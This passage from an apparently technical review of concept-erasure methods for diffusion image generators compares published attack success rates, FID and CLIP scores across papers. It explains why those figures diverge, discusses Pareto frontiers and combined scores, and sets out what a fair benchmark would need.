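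The S-GRACE paper gives ESD the same FID (13.22) and CLIP score (30.30) for church and tench. These figures more likely belong to tench, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests, erasing tench with ESD raised FID by only 1.42 points, while erasing church, parachute or garbage truck raised it by 4.25 to 8.11. If so, ESD's FID for church is unknown, and the table doesn't show whether S-GRACE, with an FID of 15.97 for church, damaged image quality more than ESD did.

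*AEGIS* has repeated figures too. For Van Gogh, the success rates of P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are 90% and 72% against AC, 84% and 52% against Forget-Me-Not, and 62% and 36% against ESD. The same three pairs appear in the same order for AGE, RECE and Receler. In the object results, AEGIS's own FIDs for parachute (17.78) and tench (17.26) equal those Zhang and colleagues published for AdvUnlearn. Both matches would be explained if some cells were left over from an older table, but the paper gives no way to check.

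Even the number of prompts seems to vary within one column. In the *AEGIS* nudity table, the P4D rates for ESD, AdvUnlearn and AEGIS match whole numbers of successes out of 141 prompts, while those for RECE, Receler and STEREO match whole numbers out of 142. One extra prompt barely changes a rate, but the difference suggests the rows come from at least two rounds of testing.

### FID on small samples

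FID tends to be too high when it uses few images, because random differences between the two sets count as distance. Suppose one number describes each image, and the real photographs and the generated images have the same mean and the same standard deviation, 3, so the true distance is 0. The two sample means will still differ by chance, and these errors can't cancel out because the difference is squared. The squared difference averages 2 × 3² / 100 = 0.18 with 100 images in each set, and 0.06 with 300.

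FID uses 2,048 numbers per image, and their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, each with some sampling error. These errors inflate the score. For large samples, the inflation is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images, so a test with 30,000 images has about a third of the inflation of a test with 10,000.

Sample size could explain the gap between the base scores. If it were the only difference, it would inflate FID by about 3.98 points at 10,000 images and 1.33 at 30,000, and the underlying FID would be 12.72 in both tests. The estimate is plausible, since Gandikota and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues also used 30,000 captions and measured 14.50 and 14.0 for the same base model. But sample size can't explain the base score of 34.86 that *FlowErase-RL* reports for Stable Diffusion v1.4.

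Sample size is a poor explanation for the gap between AdvUnlearn's two reported score increases, 0.99 and 2.64. If erasure doesn't change the inflation caused by a limited sample, subtracting the base model's score removes it. For sample size alone to explain the gap, the inflation at 10,000 images would have to be about 6.5 points for AdvUnlearn and 4.0 for the base model. Inflation grows with the variety of the images, and nothing suggests that AdvUnlearn's images are that much more varied than the base model's. Some other difference must account for most of the gap.

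The CLIP score doesn't have this problem because it is a plain average, so a smaller sample makes it less precise but not systematically higher or lower. The base scores of 31.1 and 31.34 are consistent with this.

### Reference photographs, resizing and sampling

FID also depends on which photographs the tester uses for comparison, and subtracting the base model's score doesn't remove this effect. We can again represent each image by one number and compare only the means. If the photographs have a mean of 10, the base model 11 and the erased model 12, the squared distances from the photographs are 1 and 4, so erasure appears to raise FID by 3. With different photographs whose mean is 9.5, the squared distances for the same two models are 2.25 and 6.25, so erasure appears to raise FID by 4.

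In this simplified case, shifting the photographs' mean changes the increase in FID from erasure by at most twice the size of the shift times the distance between the two models, so a small shift can matter a good deal. Moon and colleagues found that several erased models had an FID of around 4 from the base model's images, which corresponds to a distance of 2. Moving the photographs by 0.41 in the least favourable direction would then change the increase by 2 × 0.41 × 2 = 1.64, almost exactly the difference between AdvUnlearn's two results. Two sets of photographs that far apart have an FID of only 0.17 from each other. Most shifts would have a smaller effect, so the calculation shows only that a shift in the photographs could explain the difference.

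Resizing can cause the same kind of shift. Inception-v3, the network behind FID, normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while Stable Diffusion v1.4 normally generates them at 512 by 512, so the test program has to shrink them. One program may average neighbouring pixels, while another skips some and leaves jagged edges, which change the network's output even though the picture is the same. The problem is worse if the program shrinks the photographs and the generated images differently, because that difference then shows up in FID as lost image quality.

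The sampler, the number of denoising steps, the guidance scale and the starting noise all change the images that are scored. Using the same captions and noise for every model, as Xiang and colleagues did, removes some random variation from comparisons within a paper, but it doesn't make scores match across papers.

The AdvUnlearn, AEGIS and S-GRACE papers do not state the resizing method, the exact reference photographs or the sampler used in their COCO tests, so readers cannot tell which of these made AdvUnlearn's effect on FID differ between papers. Yin and colleagues also measured their own copy of the model, so the two teams may have tested slightly different weights.

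### CLIP versions

CLIP is a family of networks, and each member gives scores in a different range. Yin and colleagues used a small one, CLIP-B/32, for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and a much larger one, CLIP-H/14, for SDXL. The base models scored 31.34 and 35.94, respectively. SDXL is the better generator, which may explain part of the 4.6-point gap, but the networks and prompts also differed, so the gap doesn't measure an improvement in prompt fidelity.

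Multiplying by a constant can't convert one version into another, because the ratio between them differs by erasure method. With the larger network used by Xiang and colleagues, ESD's loss on nudity was 1.0 points, about 0.8 times the loss that Yin and colleagues measured. AdvUnlearn's loss was 2.5 points, about 1.2 times Yin and colleagues' figure.

Zhang and colleagues don't name their CLIP version, and neither does *AEGIS*. Their base score of 31.1 is close to the 31.34 measured with CLIP-B/32, so they probably used that version too. If so, the version doesn't explain why RECE loses 1.7 points in *AEGIS* but 0.39 in the S-GRACE paper. A difference between the erased models seems a more likely cause.

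### Attack budget and detector

An attack that runs longer or can change more of the prompt usually succeeds more often. For nudity, all three papers let UnlearnDiffAtk add five tokens, and both Zhang and colleagues and *AEGIS* give it 40 rounds of optimisation. The stated limits therefore don't explain why STEREO's ASR is 14.08% in one paper and 30.99% in another.

P4D results also vary between papers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, P4D succeeded against ESD on 71.27% of prompts and against UCE on 75.35%. *AEGIS* reports 87.94% and 93.62%, although its UnlearnDiffAtk rates for the same methods match the older ones exactly. Stronger attacks in *AEGIS* don't fully explain the differences, because against STEREO its P4D rate is higher than in the S-GRACE paper (45.77% compared with 29.58%) but its UnlearnDiffAtk rate is lower.

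Scores also depend on the detector's confidence threshold. Yin and colleagues count an image as a success if NudeNet finds any exposed body part with a confidence of at least 0.45. An image scored at 0.50 would count under this rule but not under a threshold of 0.60. Neither the AdvUnlearn paper nor *AEGIS* gives its threshold.

Test conditions affect the score even for the base model, before any erasure or attack. On plain risky prompts, *AEGIS* reports nudity in 100% of images, while Yin and colleagues report 92.25%, or 131 of 142. Both papers say the prompts come from the team behind UnlearnDiffAtk, so they are probably the same ones. A stricter detector or different starting noise could account for the 11 images in which Yin and colleagues found no nudity.

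Different thresholds can't explain all of the differences, because changing the threshold can't raise one model's rate while lowering another's. For Ring-A-Bell, the base model's ASR is lower in *AEGIS* than in the S-GRACE paper (83.10% against 100%), but ESD's is much higher (69.72% against 26.06%). The teams must also have used different attack prompts or different versions of ESD.

Prompt selection may explain the very low rates in *BARRIER*. Its figures of 3.40% and 4.21% don't match any whole number of successes out of 142 (the nearest rates are 3.52% and 4.23%), so *BARRIER* presumably used another set of prompts. A set with fewer prompts likely to produce nudity would lower every method's ASR.

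### Different models with the same name

For styles and objects, *AEGIS* seems to have trained its own denoiser version of AdvUnlearn. After erasing Van Gogh, this version has an ASR of 38% and an FID of 19.42, compared with 2% and 16.96 for the text-encoder version in the original paper. For church, the figures are 58% and 20.32, compared with 6% and 18.06. Both papers may be right, since they describe different models. The comparison in *AEGIS* is fair for methods that train the denoiser, but it doesn't show that AEGIS beats the version that AdvUnlearn's developers recommend.

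Software defaults can cause the same confusion. In eval-learn, a toolkit for testing erasure methods, AdvUnlearn runs for 5 training rounds by default, with a retention penalty weight of 1.0. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 rounds and a weight of 0.3. The toolkit's AdvUnlearn documentation page warns that the 5-round default is meant for quick demonstrations and that published results typically use 100 to 1,000 rounds. Anyone who missed the warning would test a model with very little erasure training, and would probably find that AdvUnlearn preserves images well but resists attacks badly.

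The toolkit's worked example for nudity raises the number of rounds to 100 and computes FID on only 1,000 images. FID uses 2,048 features, so having fewer images than features makes the covariance estimate very poor and could inflate the score by tens of points. The score could still be useful for comparing models within the same run, but not for comparing them with the published 19.34.

### Which differences can be corrected afterwards

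Some of these differences can be corrected with arithmetic, while others require the original images or the model's weights.

| Source of difference | What a correction requires |
|---|---|
| CLIP scores multiplied by 2.5 or 100 | Published scores and the factor used |
| Copied scores | The original paper, including its base score |
| Combined rows | The original scores for each version |
| Number of images | Saved images, rescored in equal numbers |
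| Reference photographs, resizing or CLIP version | Saved images, rescored with one program |
| Detector or threshold | Saved images from the attacks |
| Captions, sampler or starting noise | Model weights, to generate new images |
| Attack budget or attack prompts | Model weights, to repeat the attack |
| Part of the model trained, or training settings | Retraining with matching settings |

A reader with only the published tables can put CLIP scores on the same scale, trace copied figures and subtract each test's base score. Subtraction should remove most of the sample-size inflation, but not the effects of the reference photographs and resizing. Nobody can convert an ASR from one threshold to another without the detector's confidence score for each image.

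With saved images, researchers could correct most of the scoring differences using little computation, because rescoring doesn't require running the generator again. Correcting attack rates takes more computation, since UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a new prompt for every model and every test case. The AdvUnlearn, AEGIS, S-GRACE and STEREO papers all link to public code, so another team could train models with all four methods and test them the same way.

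## Do the published results amount to Pareto curves?

Most published results do not amount to Pareto curves, which require several versions of one method, from gentle to severe erasure, all tested under the same attack. Most papers publish only one version of each method, so their charts are scatter plots of single models. The few papers that vary erasure strength mostly measure erasure without attacking the finished model. Zhang and colleagues' test of three penalty weights is one of the few exceptions.

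### Dominance and the frontier

Take four invented models, all erased for the same concept and tested in the same way.

| Model | ASR (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 17 |
| C | 35 | 19 |
| D | 10 | 22 |

Model B dominates model C because it has a lower ASR and a lower FID. It would still dominate C if the two tied on one of these scores. Anyone who cares only about these two scores can ignore C. No model dominates A, B or D, so those three form the Pareto frontier. Moving from A to B lowers ASR by 30 points and raises FID by 2, while moving from B to D lowers ASR by 20 points and raises FID by 5. Which of the three is best depends on how much image quality the user would give up for a lower ASR.

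Each row is an operating point, the result of one setting. Suppose the developers of B and C each train with a stronger setting and reach an ASR of 8%, B with an FID of 23 and C with an FID of 20. C's method then beats model D outright and is the better choice for anyone who needs an ASR below 10%, while B's method is still better at around 30%. The two methods' curves therefore cross somewhere in between, which the original four points were not enough to predict.

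### Charts with one point per method

Saha and colleagues compare 15 methods by plotting ASR against FID for three kinds of concept and four attacks, with one point per method in each chart. The developers of each method chose its default settings, and some cared more about robustness than others. The distance between two points therefore reflects both the methods and their developers' preferences.

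PARSE may not have much of a Pareto curve. Its threshold, the number of candidate words and the guidance scale used to rank them hardly affect its ASR or FID for nudity, so users can't trade robustness for image quality by changing these settings.

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods in one pipeline with shared seeds, but again at one setting each. They say the methods occupy different points on a frontier, but only five are undominated on the study's averages for removing the named target and keeping related concepts: UCE, SEOT, TRUST, CPE and STEREO.

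Even that list depends on how one measures erasure. With prompts that hint at the target without naming it, UCE beats SEOT on both scores, and SLD beats STEREO. (SEOT and SLD both act during image generation, without changing the weights.) The target reappeared on 0.5% of these prompts with SLD and 3.5% with STEREO, and SLD kept 58.8% of related concepts, compared with 18.0% for STEREO.

Wang and colleagues also use "frontier" for the limit in their theorem, which is supposed to hold for every possible method. To test it, they solve for the constant $L$ that would put STEREO's results for each target exactly on the limit. The values are close together, from 0.0032 to 0.0035, but a limit fitted to STEREO's own results can't show that STEREO is near the best achievable.

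### Sweeps of erasure strength

The clearest early sweep comes from Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*. They first fine-tune the denoiser to draw the unwanted concept, using 30 images and an empty caption. The change in the weights is the task vector, $\tau$. They then subtract a multiple of it from the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\tau$$

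If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then $\tau$ is 0.03 for that weight, and the weight in the erased model is 0.47 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.44 at $\alpha = 2$. A single fine-tuning run therefore produces a series of erased models, so sweeping $\alpha$ takes little compute.

For each value of $\alpha$, the team plotted an erasure score against a utility score. For the erasure score, they gave the edited model the concept's name and 100 learned inputs that make the base model draw the concept, and generated an image from each. The score is the highest CLIP similarity between the name and any of these images, so lower is better. The utility score is the average CLIP similarity on six control concepts: two artists (Kilian Eng and Picasso), two objects (a garbage truck and a chain saw) and two actors (Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie).

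The charts compare edits to different groups of layers, and the best group depends on the concept. These are proper Pareto curves, but they cover only one family of edits. Six control concepts are a narrow test of utility, and neither axis can be converted to ASR or FID. The team found the 100 inputs by searching on the base model, whereas a real attacker would search on the erased model.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a more recent sweep, in which 100 celebrities are erased at once. The sweep varies one weight for erasure and another that mainly affects general image quality.

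| Erasure weight | Quality weight | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Neighbouring concepts kept (%) | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 7.70 | 93.48 | 26.41 | 17.61 |
| 900 | 50 | 3.44 | 94.42 | 26.33 | 18.33 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.85 | 93.25 | 26.29 | 19.01 |
| 1,200 | 50 | 2.03 | 89.73 | 26.24 | 19.69 |
| 900 | 20 | 3.05 | 94.01 | 26.12 | 21.05 |
| 900 | 80 | 5.67 | 93.85 | 26.44 | 17.55 |

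The first four rows trace a curve that gets steeper, which a single published setting could not show. Raising the erasure weight from 600 to 900 adds 0.17 FID points for each percentage point of recognition removed. Raising it from 900 to 1,200 adds 0.96, almost six times as much.

The last row also beats the first on all four scores, so the first does not belong on the method's Pareto curve. Raising the quality weight to 80 and leaving the erasure weight at 900 is therefore the better way to get gentler erasure. The sweep did not include an attack, so its results describe ordinary rather than robust erasure.

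*Z-Erase* (2026), a method for a newer type of transformer generator, uses the word "Pareto" differently. It proves that its training approaches "Pareto stationarity", where the gradient of the erasing loss and a weighted gradient of the preservation loss cancel out. Near such a point, no small change to the model's weights would noticeably reduce both losses. A model with very different weights could still be much better. The proof also covers only the two training losses in one run, not attack rates or image scores.

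### The frontier claim for Push–Pull

Chatthee and colleagues claim the Pareto frontier for their method, Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring, in erasing celebrities, artistic styles, and characters and products such as Mickey Mouse and the MacBook. For nudity, they claim only that it matches DUO. Their claims are better supported than most because they tested several settings of their own method and of every competing method with an adjustable erasure strength.

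Their chart varies one setting, $m_{\text{push}}$. The training loss penalises the model while the cosine similarity between the concept's new and old vectors in the cross-attention layers is above $m_{\text{push}}$. Lowering the setting from 0.80 to 0.20 forces the new vectors further from the old ones and erases more. The team fixed the other settings beforehand, choosing values for two of them by testing 30 combinations on celebrities who don't appear in the final comparison. The other methods used their recommended settings except for erasure strength, so they didn't get the same tuning.

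The chart's axes are how often a classifier or detector still recognises the concept on ordinary prompts, and CMMD, which measures distance from the base model's images. Neither involves an attack, so the claim concerns ordinary erasure. Chatthee and colleagues tested attacks only on nudity, and report one result per method.

Those single results do form a small Pareto frontier under attack. With UnlearnDiffAtk, no method in the CMMD comparison beats Push–Pull, DUO or STEREO on both scores, and Push–Pull is the least robust of the three. With CCE, DUO dominates STEREO, so STEREO is no longer on the frontier.

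### How a stronger attack changes the frontier

A stronger attack raises a model's ASR but doesn't change its FID. The increase varies greatly between models, so a stronger attack can change which models are on the frontier. The next table uses the nudity results that Saha and colleagues report for eight earlier methods, and lists the methods that no other method in the group beats on both ASR and FID.

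| Attack | Methods on the frontier |
|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | CA, AdvUnlearn, STEREO |
| CCE | CA, RECE, STEREO |
| Ring-A-Bell | CA, UCE, RECE, AdvUnlearn |
| Highest ASR of the three | CA, UCE, RECE, STEREO |

AdvUnlearn is on the frontier for two of the attacks but not for CCE, where RECE has both a lower ASR (46.79% against 67.68%) and a lower FID. A paper that tested only UnlearnDiffAtk would show AdvUnlearn on the frontier and RECE well behind it.

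CA is in every row only because it has the lowest FID of the eight methods. Ring-A-Bell succeeds against CA 88.57% of the time, so a model can be on the frontier without being robust enough to use. If PARSE's own figures are right, adding PARSE would remove all eight methods from every row.

Similarly, in the task-vector study, even a weak edit got a good erasure score with fewer than five learned inputs, yet a search on the edited model still recovered Van Gogh's style. Adding more inputs exposed the weakness, so the team chose a larger $\alpha$. The score is a maximum over the inputs, so adding inputs can't improve a given model's score.

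### How chance creates and removes dominance

In the UnlearnDiffAtk row above, STEREO is non-dominated only because its ASR is 5.41% and AdvUnlearn's is 5.42%. AdvUnlearn's FID is better by 0.89, so it would dominate STEREO if its ASR were 0.01 percentage points lower. That difference is too small to take seriously, but few papers report enough repeated runs to show which differences are real.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, they report averages and standard deviations over ten runs. They generated images for 200 nudity prompts and counted the images that a detector flagged. With one image per prompt, ESD and ACE, another fine-tuning method, both averaged 28 flagged images, with a standard deviation of 2. Their average FIDs were 18.49 and 18.45, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.14.

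ACE dominates ESD on the averages, since the two tie on failures and ACE's FID is 0.04 better. But if the errors are independent and roughly normal, ESD would have the better FID in about four out of ten single-run comparisons. With failure counts included, ACE would appear to dominate in about 30% of comparisons, ESD in about 20%, and neither in about half, so a paper that ran each method once could report any of these outcomes as a finding.

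Generating more images per prompt makes it easier to tell methods apart by failure count, but not by FID. With 20 images per prompt, ESD had 510 failures out of 4,000 and ACE had 491, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations.

Komaei Koma and colleagues propose choosing the starting noise during training so that erasure concentrates on the noise that still produces the concept. Applied to Receler, this cut failures from 693 to 326 and FID from 18.66 to 17.27. Both changes are far larger than run-to-run variation. Applied to ACE, it cut failures from 491 to 60 but raised FID by 0.52, so neither version of ACE dominates the other on those two scores.

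Testing with one seed can also miss failures that occur without an attack, when a user simply generates another image from the same prompt. The team took the prompts that looked safe with the benchmark's fixed seed and tried 20 other seeds. Nudity returned in 4% of ACE's images, 7% of ESD's, 12% of Receler's and 25% of those from a fourth method, EAP.

### Combined scores

Saha and colleagues propose a single number, the Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS). They argue that when papers report robustness and utility separately, it's hard to tell whether a method balances the two. BEUS first converts each measure to a scale on which higher is better, then takes the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

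$$\text{BEUS} = \frac{2RU}{R+U}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR}}{100}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{1+\ln(1+\text{FID})}$$

The paper doesn't give a base for "log", but its derivative of $U$ is correct only for natural logarithms, so the base is presumably $e$.

BEUS rises whenever ASR or FID falls and the other stays the same, so it never ranks a dominated model above the model that dominates it. It also gives readers a single column to sort by. But when neither of two models dominates the other, their ranking depends on how the formula weights robustness against FID.

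A model with perfect erasure that keeps Zhang and colleagues' base FID of 16.70 has $R = 1$ and $U = 1/(1 + \ln 17.70) = 0.258$, so its BEUS is 2 × 0.258 / 1.258 = 0.41. An ideal result therefore scores less than half the maximum, because $U$ counts the base model's ordinary distance from real photographs as damage. The formula gives the following scores for the rest of their nudity results.

| Model | ASR (%) | FID | BEUS |
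|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect erasure, base FID | 0 | 16.70 | 0.410 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13 | 19.34 | 0.379 |
| SalUn | 11.27 | 33.62 | 0.353 |
| ScissorHands | 7.04 | 128.53 | 0.288 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11 | 233.31 | 0.267 |
| ESD | 73.24 | 18.18 | 0.260 |
| UCE | 79.58 | 17.10 | 0.227 |

The top of the table is sensible, but EraseDiff ranks above ESD and UCE even though its generator is broken. The logarithm compresses FID so much that an increase from 16.70 to 233.31 lowers $U$ only from 0.258 to 0.155, while $R$ can range from 0 to 1. ESD would rank above EraseDiff with three fewer successful attacks out of 142, but a useful score shouldn't place the two so close together.

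The exchange rate between FID and ASR also varies by model. One point of FID is worth about three points of ASR near AdvUnlearn's scores, but only about 0.4 points near ESD's. Users' preferences are unlikely to change in exactly this way.

One way to fix the formula is to replace FID with its increase over the base model's FID. Perfect erasure with no increase would then score 1, ESD 0.35 and EraseDiff 0.27. But erasure sometimes lowers FID, and the fix fails in those cases, so it would be safer to use the distance from the base model's own images.

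The paper's appendix also describes a calculation that differs from the formula. It averages ASR over several tests and combines FID with CLIP score, LPIPS and another image distance, but gives no method for combining them. Averaging can hide a high ASR on a single test. Over the five attack tests for nudity, AdvUnlearn has a lower average ASR than RECE (19.8% against 29.4%) but a higher worst result (67.68% against 54.01%).

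Other combined scores also miss some kinds of damage. The celebrity sweep reports a score that matches the harmonic mean of erasure and the preservation of neighbouring concepts. It gives 95.48 to the default setting and 95.46 to the setting with a quality weight of 20, although the second has an FID 2.72 points worse. Wang and colleagues report a "DamageGap", the share of unrelated concepts kept minus the share of related concepts kept. It works for their purpose, which is to detect damage concentrated near the target, but it would fail as an overall grade because a model that could no longer draw anything would have a perfect gap of zero.

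### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would start from one base model and use the same captions, sampler, image scoring and detector for every method, since differences in these make figures from separate papers hard to combine. It would also train each method at several settings and tune all the methods a similar amount.

Each model would then face several attacks, and its robustness score would be the highest success rate among them. The set should include plain prompts that name the erased object, because Concept Inversion alone would make Pham and colleagues' task-vector models look better than they are. Across ten objects, those models drew the erased object only 0.2% of the time under Concept Inversion, but 10.8% of the time with plain prompts. For ESD, the rates were 60.1% under Concept Inversion and 0.2% with plain prompts.

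Smaller differences in FID take more repeated runs to confirm. With the variation that Komaei Koma and colleagues measured, one run of each method is enough to detect a gap of one FID point. Confirming the 0.04 gap between ESD and ACE would take about 90 runs of each, so it is reasonable to treat the two as tied.

The last step is to compare utility at equal ASR. Few models will have exactly the same ASR, so this requires interpolating between neighbouring settings. The celebrity sweep can illustrate this, with recognition rate in place of ASR. Lowering the quality weight to 20 gave a recognition rate of 3.05% and an FID of 21.05. Linear interpolation between the erasure-weight settings at 3.44% and 2.85% gives an FID of about 18.8 at the same rate. At that rate, lowering the quality weight therefore raises FID by about 2.3 points more than raising the erasure weight does.

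Each of these requirements has been met somewhere, but apparently not all in one study.

| Study | Methods compared | Settings per method | Test of erasure in the main comparison | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 13 | One | Direct and indirect prompts | Not reported |
| Chatthee and colleagues | 8 | Several where adjustable | Ordinary prompts | Not reported |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | 9 | One, plus a modified version of four | Ordinary prompts, 20 seeds | Ten |
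| Pham and colleagues | Task vectors only | Several | 100 inputs found on the base model | Not reported |

Moon and colleagues' benchmark also puts seven methods through one pipeline, but at one setting each and with only one robust method among them.

Among toolkits, eval-learn comes fairly close to supporting a Pareto curve. Its AdvUnlearn module uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, lets the user change the retention weight, and can save a trained model and run several tests on it. A team could trace a curve by raising the number of training rounds from the default of five and repeating the run with different weights. The tests listed for the module include an attack called MMA-Diffusion but not UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D or CCE, so the team would have to add those. Training three models at each of five weights would take about 12 days on one graphics card at the speed Yin and colleagues measured for AdvUnlearn,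 not counting the time for attacks.
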